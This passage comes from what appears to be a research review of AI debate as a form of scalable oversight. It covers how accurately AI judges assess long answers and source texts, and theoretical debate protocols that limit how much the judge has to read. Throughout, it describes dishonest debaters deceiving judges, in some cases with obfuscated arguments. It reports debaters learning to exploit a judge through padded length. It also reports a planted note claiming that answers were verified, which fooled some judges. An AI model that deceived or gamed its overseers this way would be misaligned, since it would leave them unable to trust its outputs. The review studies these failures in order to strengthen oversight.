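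Discussion lengthens the context because each judge reads the others' arguments as well as the debate. Seven judges produce more text than three, yet the clear gain came from mixed panels of seven. The extra reading did not cancel the benefit of hearing from different models. But each judge on the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the gain may not be due to the models alone.

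### Debate training and padded transcripts

The debaters in the experiments above were not trained against the judge. Such training could make a judge's preferences more harmful. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Critiques grew longer and longer in the preliminary runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which suggests that debaters can learn to win over a judge with length. A judge's preference for longer arguments could therefore decide debates during training, even if it made little difference between untrained debaters. The main runs had word limits, so they provide little evidence about how a judge would cope with long critiques.

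None of these experiments used the padded-debate design, in which a judge reads the same arguments with and without irrelevant text. The closest is an attempt by Khan and colleagues to improve their judges by placing complete debates about other questions, with the correct answers, before the debate to be judged. Each example had fewer than 1,600 tokens, so four could add nearly 6,400. GPT-4-Turbo became about six percentage points more accurate with four examples, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as more were added. Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement with six examples.

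The example debates were irrelevant to the question but could teach the judge how to assess a debate, so their net effect combines instruction with distraction. GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline is consistent with weaker judges being easier to distract. Researchers could test this directly by replacing them with unrelated text of the same length, which would remove the instruction.

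## How well do AI judges assess long answers and long source material?

Researchers who study AI judges outside debate have given them inputs much longer than an 800-token transcript. Either the answer itself is long, like a forty-page legal memo, or the judge has to check a short answer against long source material, like a sixty-page contract. Judges make many mistakes in both cases. With long answers, the kind of task seems to matter more than the length. With long source material, small judges become less accurate as the material grows, while at least one large judge stays about as accurate up to 32,000 tokens.

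### Long answers

Most tests of AI judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, a collection of six datasets with human verdicts, in which the texts to be judged average about 9,200 tokens. To study length, they split each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) across those groups. The judges had no reference answers or marking criteria.

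In five of the datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge and the human raters had the same preference. In VerifyBench, it is the share of answers that the judge correctly labelled right or wrong. The table averages the four judges' accuracy over all lengths.

| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Median length in tokens | Accuracy | Trend as texts get longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
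| VerifyBench | Whether the final answer of a long chain of reasoning is correct | 1,693 | 58% | Falls |
| RealDeepResearch | Structure, presentation and bias of research reports | 9,610 | 46% | Falls |
| SurGE | Structure and content of four surveys of the same scientific topic | 35,949 | 69% for structure, 74% for content | Falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | Coverage, insight, readability and relevance of research reports | 9,605 | 60% | Peaks in the second-shortest group |
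| WritingPreferenceBench | Which of two creative texts is better | 2,179 | 58% | No fall, and a rise for some judges |
| MA | Which of two medical reviews offers more insight | 4,516 | 51% | Differs between judges |

Accuracy fell with length in three datasets, but length doesn't explain the differences between datasets. The two sets of research reports have almost the same median length but different trends. In SurGE, each judge reads all four surveys at once, about 115,000 tokens on average, yet the judges did better there than on any other dataset.

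The fall within SurGE may have little to do with length either. One of the four surveys comes from a simple system that writes about 2,200 tokens, while two of the other systems are more elaborate and average over 42,000. The pairs with the shortest average length therefore include the simple system's survey, which is probably easy to tell from the others. The longest pairs compare the two elaborate systems, whose surveys may be closer in quality.

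VerifyBench is the closest to a debate judge's task, because each answer is either right or wrong. But models tend to write more when a problem is hard, so the longer answers may also be answers to harder problems. When judges had a correct answer to compare against, their error rate, averaged over all judges, fell from 45% to 18%, even though the input was slightly longer. Most of the errors therefore came from not knowing the right answer, and a judge that has to solve the problem itself would have the same difficulty with short answers.

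The other datasets require broader judgements. To assess a report's structure, a judge has to compare distant sections, so a longer report requires more comparisons. WritingPreferenceBench pairs texts of similar length and removes those with factual or grammatical errors, so the judge's choice is a matter of taste. MA has only 90 distinct comparisons, or about 22 per length group, so it can reveal only a very large trend.

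Chen and colleagues also describe individual failures. In one, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might face in any direction. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on general topics, with a few sentences on the uncertain direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human raters gave it 5.87. The researchers conclude that broad coverage can hide a failure to answer the question. One case can't show how often this happens, and Qwen3-Max may give high scores in general. Still, a memo about the supply contract could mislead a judge this way if it had thirty pages on cancellation law and one line on clause 41.

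Elaboration can also sway a judge when answers are shorter. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, used a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers written in more or less detail. Kev-4B, a small judge that outputs probabilities without writing any reasoning, was right 88% of the time when the correct answer was more elaborate and 62% when the wrong answer was. For OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6, the figures were 92% and 84%. The gap disappeared when Kev-4B had a reference answer. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found a similar preference in programming chats, where judges favoured longer explanations of code and developers favoured shorter ones.

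Some judges of long answers showed severe position bias. When LongJudgeBench swapped the order of two creative texts, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times, and therefore a different text, in 79% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 11%. For the medical reviews, the rates ranged from 21% to 56%. The better text is often hard to identify in these tasks, so a judge with no clear preference may choose by position.

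### Short answers judged against long material

A reward model scores or ranks answers so that developers can train another model on the results. Some output only a number, while others write a verdict and an explanation, which makes them AI judges in the sense used here. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built LongRewardBench to test whether reward models can assess an answer against a long source text.

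The questions, source texts and correct answers came from existing datasets. A range of models answered the questions, and an automatic measure scored each answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary in the same order. The judge reads the source text, which can be up to 128,000 tokens long, and either picks the better of two answers or ranks three or four. Its judgment counts as correct if it agrees with the automatic scores.

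This method produces many test items easily, but the scores can be wrong. A good summary in original wording may get a lower ROUGE-L score than a poor one that copies phrases from the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the scores on 80% of the mathematics pairs but only 37% of the code pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Either Gemini often failed to give a usable verdict on code, or some of the worse answers have higher scores.

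Tang and colleagues first tested four models on two kinds of task, with 150 items in each length range. Most did well below 1,000 tokens, and one 70-billion-parameter judge was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. The researchers present this as a general limit of current reward models. Their results for the full set of tasks are more mixed:

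| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 58% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 60% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 45% | 46% | 37% |
| Selene Mini 8B | 58% | 51% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Con-J 7B | 65% | 27% | 19% | 1% |

All six judges score above 50% at 4,000 tokens. Two of them do best at 128,000, but extra text is unlikely to make a choice easier, so the pairs at that length were probably easier in some other way. Comparing scores across lengths therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length. Comparing judges at the same length is safer, and the gap between the best and worst judge grows from 21 points at 4,000 tokens to 80 points at 128,000.

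Many of the low scores can't come only from judges failing to tell the better answer from the worse one, because a judge that guessed would still be right about half the time. Con-J, which was built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, scored 1%, so it almost never gave a usable correct verdict. When the researchers read the judges' outputs, they found verdicts in the wrong format, verdicts that ignored the source text, and explanations that contradicted their own verdicts.

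They then trained several models to judge long inputs. To get reliable training examples, they picked out the relevant passages, had a strong model judge the answers using only those passages, and then put the irrelevant passages back. A second stage of training rewarded verdicts that matched their explanations. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across all lengths rose from 38% to 62%, and Con-J's from 31% to 58%. On an established test with short inputs, Con-J did as well as before, while Qwen3-8B lost about three points. Some of the gain must come from better formatting, since the models started well below chance.

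A further experiment used the retrained Con-J to choose training data, as reward models are used in practice. A small model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, Con-J picked the one it judged better, and the small model then trained on the chosen answers. Its results on a separate long-context test improved. They did not improve when a reward model without long-context training picked the answers. An AI judge that reads long material badly can therefore fail to provide useful training signal, even if it is accurate on short inputs.

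### Small and large judges on the same items

Subramanian gave newer models 243 of the paired LongRewardBench items, with source texts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Of these, 27 were too long for Kev-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The table covers the other 216, with the answers in the same order for each judge. Jev is another model that outputs probabilities without reasoning, and Haiku and Opus are the smallest and largest of Anthropic's Claude models in the test.

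| Judge | 4,000 (59 items) | 8,000 (59 items) | 16,000 (48 items) | 32,000 (41 items) | 64,000 (9 items) | All 216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78% | 59% | 56% | 56% | 44% | 63% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78% | 66% | 67% | 61% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73% | 76% | 75% | 59% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 80% | 71% | 65% | 73% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
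| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 85% | 85% | 77% | 80% | 78% | 82% |

At 4,000 tokens, Kev-4B was statistically indistinguishable from the larger judges. It trailed GPT-5.6 without reasoning by 25 points at 8,000 tokens and by 24 points at 32,000. Over all 216 items, it trailed Haiku by about 9 points, Opus by 10 and GPT-5.6 by 19, all statistically significant differences. GPT-5.6 showed no clear decline, which suggests that the longer items were not harder in themselves. But each length group contains different questions, so the longer items could still be harder for small models for reasons other than length.

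A judge's size and general ability don't fully determine its rank. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-5.6 on several short tests in the same paper but scored about ten points lower here. Allowing GPT-5.6 to reason made little difference. Position bias may also explain some of Kev-4B's errors, because reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict in 39% of pairs on a separate test of short answers.

The results at 64,000 tokens are very weak evidence. Kev-4B's 44% is four correct answers out of nine, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 79%. Even the groups of 41 to 59 items have margins of error of 10 to 15 points, so small differences between neighbouring columns are not evidence of a real change in accuracy.

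Models that screen records of AI activity also tend to miss more safety problems as the records get longer, though how much more varies by model.

### Inputs that do not fit

Some apparent length effects occur because the input exceeds the judge's context window. Two of Subramanian's judges, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, have 32,000-token context windows, and each scored about 46% on the full 243 items. They left 92 and 86 items unanswered, mostly because the input was too long, and the scoring counted those as errors. On the items they answered, they scored 74% and 70%. Another judge, Clef-flash, scored only 44% on the items it answered, so a larger window alone would not have made it reliable.

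Chen and colleagues also count an input that exceeds the context window as an error. In their experiments, this happened mainly when they added reference answers and marking criteria to texts that were already long. Their comparison of length groups used neither, so these errors are less likely to have caused the trends.

A rejected input produces an error message, but if the software around the judge cuts the input to fit, the judge still returns a verdict, which may give no sign that text was missing. A judge that receives only the first 32,000 tokens of the 40,000-token contract doesn't see the last fifth. If clause 41 is in that part, the judge will probably accept the false "yes", however carefully it reads.

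Cutting text to fit a judge's context window removes evidence. In a length effect, the judge has the evidence but still gets the answer wrong. The pattern of errors can distinguish the two. If cutting causes the errors, the judge fails when the decisive passage comes after the cut but does as well as usual when it comes before. A larger window fixes the cutting problem but doesn't help a judge that overlooks a clause in its input.

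Subramanian tested judges on shortened records of web agents. Each judge saw at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step and 12,000 characters of the final web page. Kev-4B distinguished successful attempts from failed ones about as well as Haiku did. No judge saw the full records, so the test can't show whether shortening them helped by removing distractions or hurt by removing evidence.

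Unusable verdicts can make judges look worse at judging than they are, even when the input fits in their context window. Mittal and colleagues had 13 judges predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had preferred. In programming chats, where the answers were about fifty times as long as in code completion, Selene 1 Mini was right 19% of the time and GPT-5 mini 58%. When the researchers counted only valid verdicts that stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped, the two scored 64% and 66%. These scores imply that Selene gave usable verdicts on only about 30% of pairs and GPT-5 mini on about 88%.

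Selene's main weakness was therefore that it seldom gave a stable, valid verdict. Its accuracy on the pairs where it did probably overstates its ability, because a judge is more likely to be consistent when the choice is easy. The best judges in the study were only 6 to 18 points better than guessing, which may partly be because developers' tastes differ. In a sample of 30 examples per setting, the majority of human annotators agreed with the original developer 67% to 83% of the time.

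### What changes when the judge hears both sides

Scalable oversight usually relies on a weak judge, so the gap between Kev-4B and GPT-5.6 matters more for debate than the average accuracy of all judges. An 800-token transcript is well below the length at which that gap opened, but attaching the whole contract puts the input well above it. In the hidden-story experiments, judges did better with the full text than with a debate, but most of those texts were around 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. With a 40,000-token contract, a small judge might lose more accuracy from the added length than it gains from the extra evidence.

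Debate could also correct some of the errors that judges make without it. In the catalyst example, a critic could have pointed out that the 12,000-token answer barely addressed the direction of the field. The judge would then have known which few sentences to check, much as a judge with a reference answer knows what to compare. Judges in VerifyBench did much better with references, which shows that they can use such help well even when the answer is long.

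However, a critique is less trustworthy than a reference the judge knows is correct, because the critique may be mistaken or deliberately misleading. Some judges in the debate experiments repeated the critic's objection without checking it. A false objection that cites clause 23 could send a weak judge to the wrong part of the contract.

Most of the answers in these benchmarks came from models that were not trying to mislead a particular judge. Subramanian tested a simple form of manipulation by adding to wrong answers a note that someone had verified them. Among the 14 models that output only probabilities, the note reversed at most 5% of correct verdicts for five models and between 17% and 49% for the other nine. The large general-purpose judges almost always ignored it. The note was a sentence or two long, so the harm did not come from length. Subramanian had told every judge to ignore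 claims about grading, but in a debate the opponent could also warn the judge that this particular claim was false.

Researchers could use LongRewardBench to test whether that kind of warning makes up for the drawback of reading more. They could assign a debater to each of the two answers and have the same judge decide with and without the debaters' arguments, at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The advantage of debate should grow with the length of the source text if the arguments help the judge find the relevant passages, but shrink if they mainly add distractors, especially for judges like Kev-4B.

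## Can a debate be arranged so that the judge reads only a small part of it?

In theory, the judge can decide a debate after reading only a tiny part of it. Two debaters can narrow a dispute about a million numbers to a single number, so the judge can ignore almost all the others. This works only if the judge answers the remaining question correctly and the honest debater can find the other side's mistake. Neither condition is certain to hold in an argument about a contract or a research report.

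### Halving a disputed sum

The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Suppose a list contains 1,048,576 numbers, which is 2 to the power of 20. One debater, Alice, claims that they add up to 5,000,007. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the true total is 5,000,000. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice states the sum of the first half of the list and the sum of the second half. The judge checks that the two add up to her total.
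2. Bob picks the half whose sum he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

Because Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her half-sums must be wrong. She can put the whole error of 7 in one half or split it into 3 and 4, but she can't remove it. After 20 rounds, she is left claiming, for example, that the 812,044th number is 12. The judge looks it up, finds a 5 and decides for Bob. If Alice's total had been right, all her half-sums could have been right, and Bob would have had no error to expose.

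The judge reads 42 numbers: the total, two half-sums in each round and one number from the list. A list twice as long would add only one round.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some very large number. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, repeatedly halve the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The same method works for a long simulation, where Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point.

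Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know which half is wrong. A computer can easily add a million numbers, but counting the primes among all numbers of up to 200 binary digits would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any computer could finish. Their theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Following one line of argument

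Most disputes form a tree, in which every claim has several possible objections and every objection has several possible replies. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, the debaters follow a single path through this tree. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob says Bali is better, Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If she switches to Hawaii instead, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska wasn't the best choice. When both sides play well, the path they take is evidence about all the paths they left out.

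Irving and colleagues proved a version of this for ideal debaters and a judge whose work grows only polynomially with the size of the question (like n² or n³ for size n, rather than 2ⁿ). Such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

They also suggested that debaters could reveal small pieces of a question or answer too big for the judge, such as a 100-page report. This works only if the debaters can't forge the pieces. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its 784 pixels. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

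The liar succeeded most often by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have needed to point to a blank spot. Excerpts from a contract have the same weakness, since no quotation can show that a clause is missing.

### How few bits the judge needs

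Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They model the judge as a verifier, a fixed procedure that reads one bit at a time and chooses each bit based on what it has already read. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a verifier needs to read, from the input and the transcript together, for the honest debater always to be able to win. Parts of the transcript that the verifier doesn't read aren't counted.

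Their most concrete result concerns problems that a circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which typically combines two bits into one. For a circuit with s gates,

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3

where the logarithm is to base 2. The proof is a short debate:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or writes down the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
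3. The verifier reads Bob's number, which takes log s bits. It then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more, and checks them.

With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the verifier reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If the numbers in the disputed sum have 32 bits each, adding them takes very roughly 170 million gates, so the verifier would read about 31 bits, slightly less than one number from the list. But Alice has to write down about 170 million values, and Bob has to check them.

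The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can efficiently decide:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here n is the number of bits in the input, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. The "/poly" means that the judge gets a limited amount of help that depends only on the length of the input. To prove that so few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate and a judge who reads all of it. That judge's work can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. Alice adds the output of every gate in the circuit to the transcript, Bob points to one gate, and the verifier checks it. If the circuit has n³ gates, for example, the logarithm of that number is only three times log n, so the amount of reading stays small.

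No protocol can do much better. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the verifier must read Ω(log n) bits, meaning at least a fixed multiple of log n. After each bit, the verifier has at most two choices of where to look next, depending on the bit's value. A verifier that reads ℓ bits could therefore look in at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) places, which is fewer than 2^ℓ. All n input bits must be among those places, so ℓ must be at least log n. Letting the verifier choose places at random saves at most about three bits if it has to be right two-thirds of the time.

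The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is the lower bound. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, where n is the input length in bits, the upper bound is 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

Earlier theorists had studied similar limits. In 1993, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that a verifier that makes random choices can decide any PSPACE problem after reading a constant number of bits of a debate. This doesn't contradict the newer lower bound, because their verifier could also read the whole input without that counting toward the constant. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz later studied verifiers whose memory stays the same size however long the debate is.

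### What the theorem takes for granted

A verifier that checks a logic gate never gets it wrong. If a real judge misread each of the 23 bits 1% of the time, it would make at least one mistake in about 21% of debates, and one mistake can reverse the verdict. Reading each bit three times and taking the majority would reduce this to under 1% if the mistakes were random.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a judge reliably misjudges 1,000 of the million gates. It would be wrong only 0.1% of the time on gates chosen at random. But Bob chooses the gate, so if he knows which gates those are, he can pick one every time and defeat an honest Alice. Narrowing a debate protects the judge from irrelevant text, but it also lets a debater choose which question the judge answers.

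Irving and colleagues worry about one such weakness in people, who may accept a false opening statement because they already believe it.

The theorem also preserves whatever verdict the original judge would have reached. An AI judge is a calculation, so in principle Alice could write out every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a 40,000-token contract, the verifier would need only about 60 bits to check one disputed step. This would confirm that the model had calculated its verdict correctly, but if irrelevant clauses had misled the model, the verifier would confirm the wrong verdict.

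Ordinary arguments also have nothing like a circuit's wiring, which determines exactly which bits a gate depends on. In the contract dispute, a definition on page 2 might say whether the twelve months in clause 41 begin at signing or at the first delivery. A judge who reads only clauses 14 and 41 could get the date wrong. The debaters can quote the definition, but then the judge has more to read, and someone has to notice that the definition matters.

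Irving and colleagues discuss a harder case, where the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge doesn't know. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. The debaters narrow this down to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms, and the judge has to decide whether it follows from statements that both sides accept. The judge can sometimes tell from the form of the inference alone, but a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. Irving and colleagues also imagine a judge who can follow only three statements of a 100-statement debate at a time. Their theorem still holds for such a judge, but they expect people to make more mistakes this way.

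Some conclusions rest on many pieces of evidence. One side can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason debate may fail for research, where evidence is often correlated. If ten experiments use the same faulty instrument, their results are not independent, and a judge who examines only one experiment may not see the problem.

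Nobody knows yet whether judging a debate between real language models takes as little reading as the theorem suggests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open question, as well as what happens when the verifier is also a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit.

### Holding debaters to what they meant

A debater can also exploit the fact that the judge sees only one branch. A summary in the discussion of Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) gives an example. A dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself, but both include 5, so the true total is four.

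Barnes, Christiano and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant, and the copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed since. Here, the opponent would ask whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5. The dishonest debater must either settle on one meaning, which makes one of the two counts wrong, or risk contradicting its own copy.

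In the digit experiment, the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. The honest debater won only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

In complexity theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* also calls its method cross-examination, but there Alice commits to a whole calculation before Bob picks a step. Both versions stop Alice from changing her account to suit the question.

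### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination doesn't help when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate.

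Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but finding out which would require progress on a factoring problem that nobody can solve. They think debate could handle this particular case, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this kind.

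A more general recipe starts with any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argues for two sub-claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. The debater can split both sub-claims in a similar way to get four statements, one of which is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 statements, and only one is false.

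This tree has the same shape as the disputed sum, where Bob can find the error in 20 choices by calculating which half is wrong each time. In this tree, he may have no better method than guessing, and 20 guesses lead to the false statement about once in a million debates.

The judge can't distrust every long argument, because honest arguments can also have many steps that all have to be right. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound, the other says it must contain an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. In some of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

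The honest debater could object that the argument looks suspicious. An experienced physicist may sense that an approach will get messy, but would find that hard to prove to a judge who hasn't solved many physics problems. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in their examples, so it isn't clear how often such arguments would defeat a determined opponent.

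They conclude that debate can be trusted when the argument is short enough for the debaters to search completely, or when it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 30 at random finds it only 3% of the time. If the conclusion is wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, 30 checks find a false step in a wrong argument about 96% of the time.

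The contract dispute is an example of the first situation. Sixty pages are too much for some judges, but a strong debater can read every clause and point to clause 41. The problem is more serious for the output of an AI agent that has worked for hours on a research question.

### Debates for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that don't require unlimited computing power. The honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random. This was a gap in the original proposal, because a dishonest debater could choose the random events in a simulation so that each step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely.

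The honest debater still has to work through the whole argument in a form that a person could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this can be impossible. An AI system may reach its answer by a short argument that only another AI system can follow, while the version people can follow is too long to produce. The debaters would then have to use the short version to decide which parts of the long one to explore, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

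In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to get around it. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can dispute these estimates, and the debate continues on a sub-claim.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can say that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, and together they leave serious doubt about a conclusion that needs all 1,000 steps.

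A dishonest estimator could give the same answer to an honest prover whose 1,000 steps are all true. The prover would then have to prove that the right probability is 100% rather than 99.9%, which may be just as hard. The protocol therefore requires the stability that Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on, so the honest prover must find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in probability.

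### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice claims that most published papers in a field support a certain statistical assumption. Each sub-claim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, Bob doesn't need to read them all. For her conclusion to be false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of the papers on her list, since 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. If Bob picks a paper from the list at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a false sub-claim.

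If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one mistake would overturn the majority. Checking one paper at random might have only a 2% chance of finding that mistake. Li and colleagues let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if her conclusion is true.

They measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. For every set B of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must satisfy

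Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, added up over the sub-claims in B

The smallest possible total weight is ρ. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. ρ is about 4 for a two-thirds majority, 50 for 50 papers out of 99, and 1,000 for an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right.

The debate repeats this on the chosen sub-claim, down to a depth of d, where the judge answers a single question. Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least

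ρ^(−d)

If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, with ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, one run of the debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time, and the judge would answer at most 190 questions, compared with 970,299 in the complete tree.

Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which of them are false, so hiding the flaw no longer protects Alice. However, some true claims have no argument robust enough to pass. The protocol also doesn't help with the disputed sum. Both half-sums have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each of the 20 levels, and if Bob can't add, he would catch a false total about once in a million debates. The original method is far better for that dispute because it uses what Bob knows.

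The new protocol has two theoretical advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, rather than on average over many questions. Bob can also follow the same honest procedure whatever Alice does, whereas in the earlier protocol his winning strategy could depend on hers in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they ran no training experiments.

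They also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better on the same argument, because finding the flaw takes a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. This "instance-optimal" result assumes that the judge is a black box, which the debaters can question but not inspect, and that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. A protocol that used knowledge of how the judge works might need fewer questions, but Li and colleagues doubt that the best-known methods for doing this could apply to human judgement.

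Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses only one AI system, which has to prove its answer to the verifier. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the calculation can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers from the judge, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The calculation also has to be fixed in advance, while Li and colleagues' debaters can break down a claim as they go.

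### Allowing for a judge that is sometimes wrong

Li and colleagues' protocol still relies on the judge to answer the final question correctly. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

To account for this uncertainty, the proposal has Alice argue that a claim is true and lets Bob overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on a few answers that might be mistaken. If Bob can reverse the outcome this way, the system should report that it is uncertain instead of giving a verdict. For ideal debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument can withstand any such set of errors.

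Bob would overrule more questions than he could list, so the system saves a copy of him at the start, called Cliff, and asks Cliff about each question separately. It resets Cliff each time and tests him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't overrule too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post leaves open how to avoid this.

It is also unclear which set of questions the fraction should be measured on. A judge might be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the questions it gets wrong. It would then be wrong on most of the questions it received. Researchers can record which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about those.

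A commenter on the post asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. This second method would show how cautious the system can be while still doing useful work, which may be less cautious than the judge's errors require.

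The reader also pointed out that almost any single dispute concerns a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob can overrule every answer relevant to the dispute, Alice can hardly ever win. In the contract dispute, if Bob could overrule everything the judge concludes about clause 41, he would force a report of uncertainty however clear the clause was.

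## Which practical measures help a judge with a long record?

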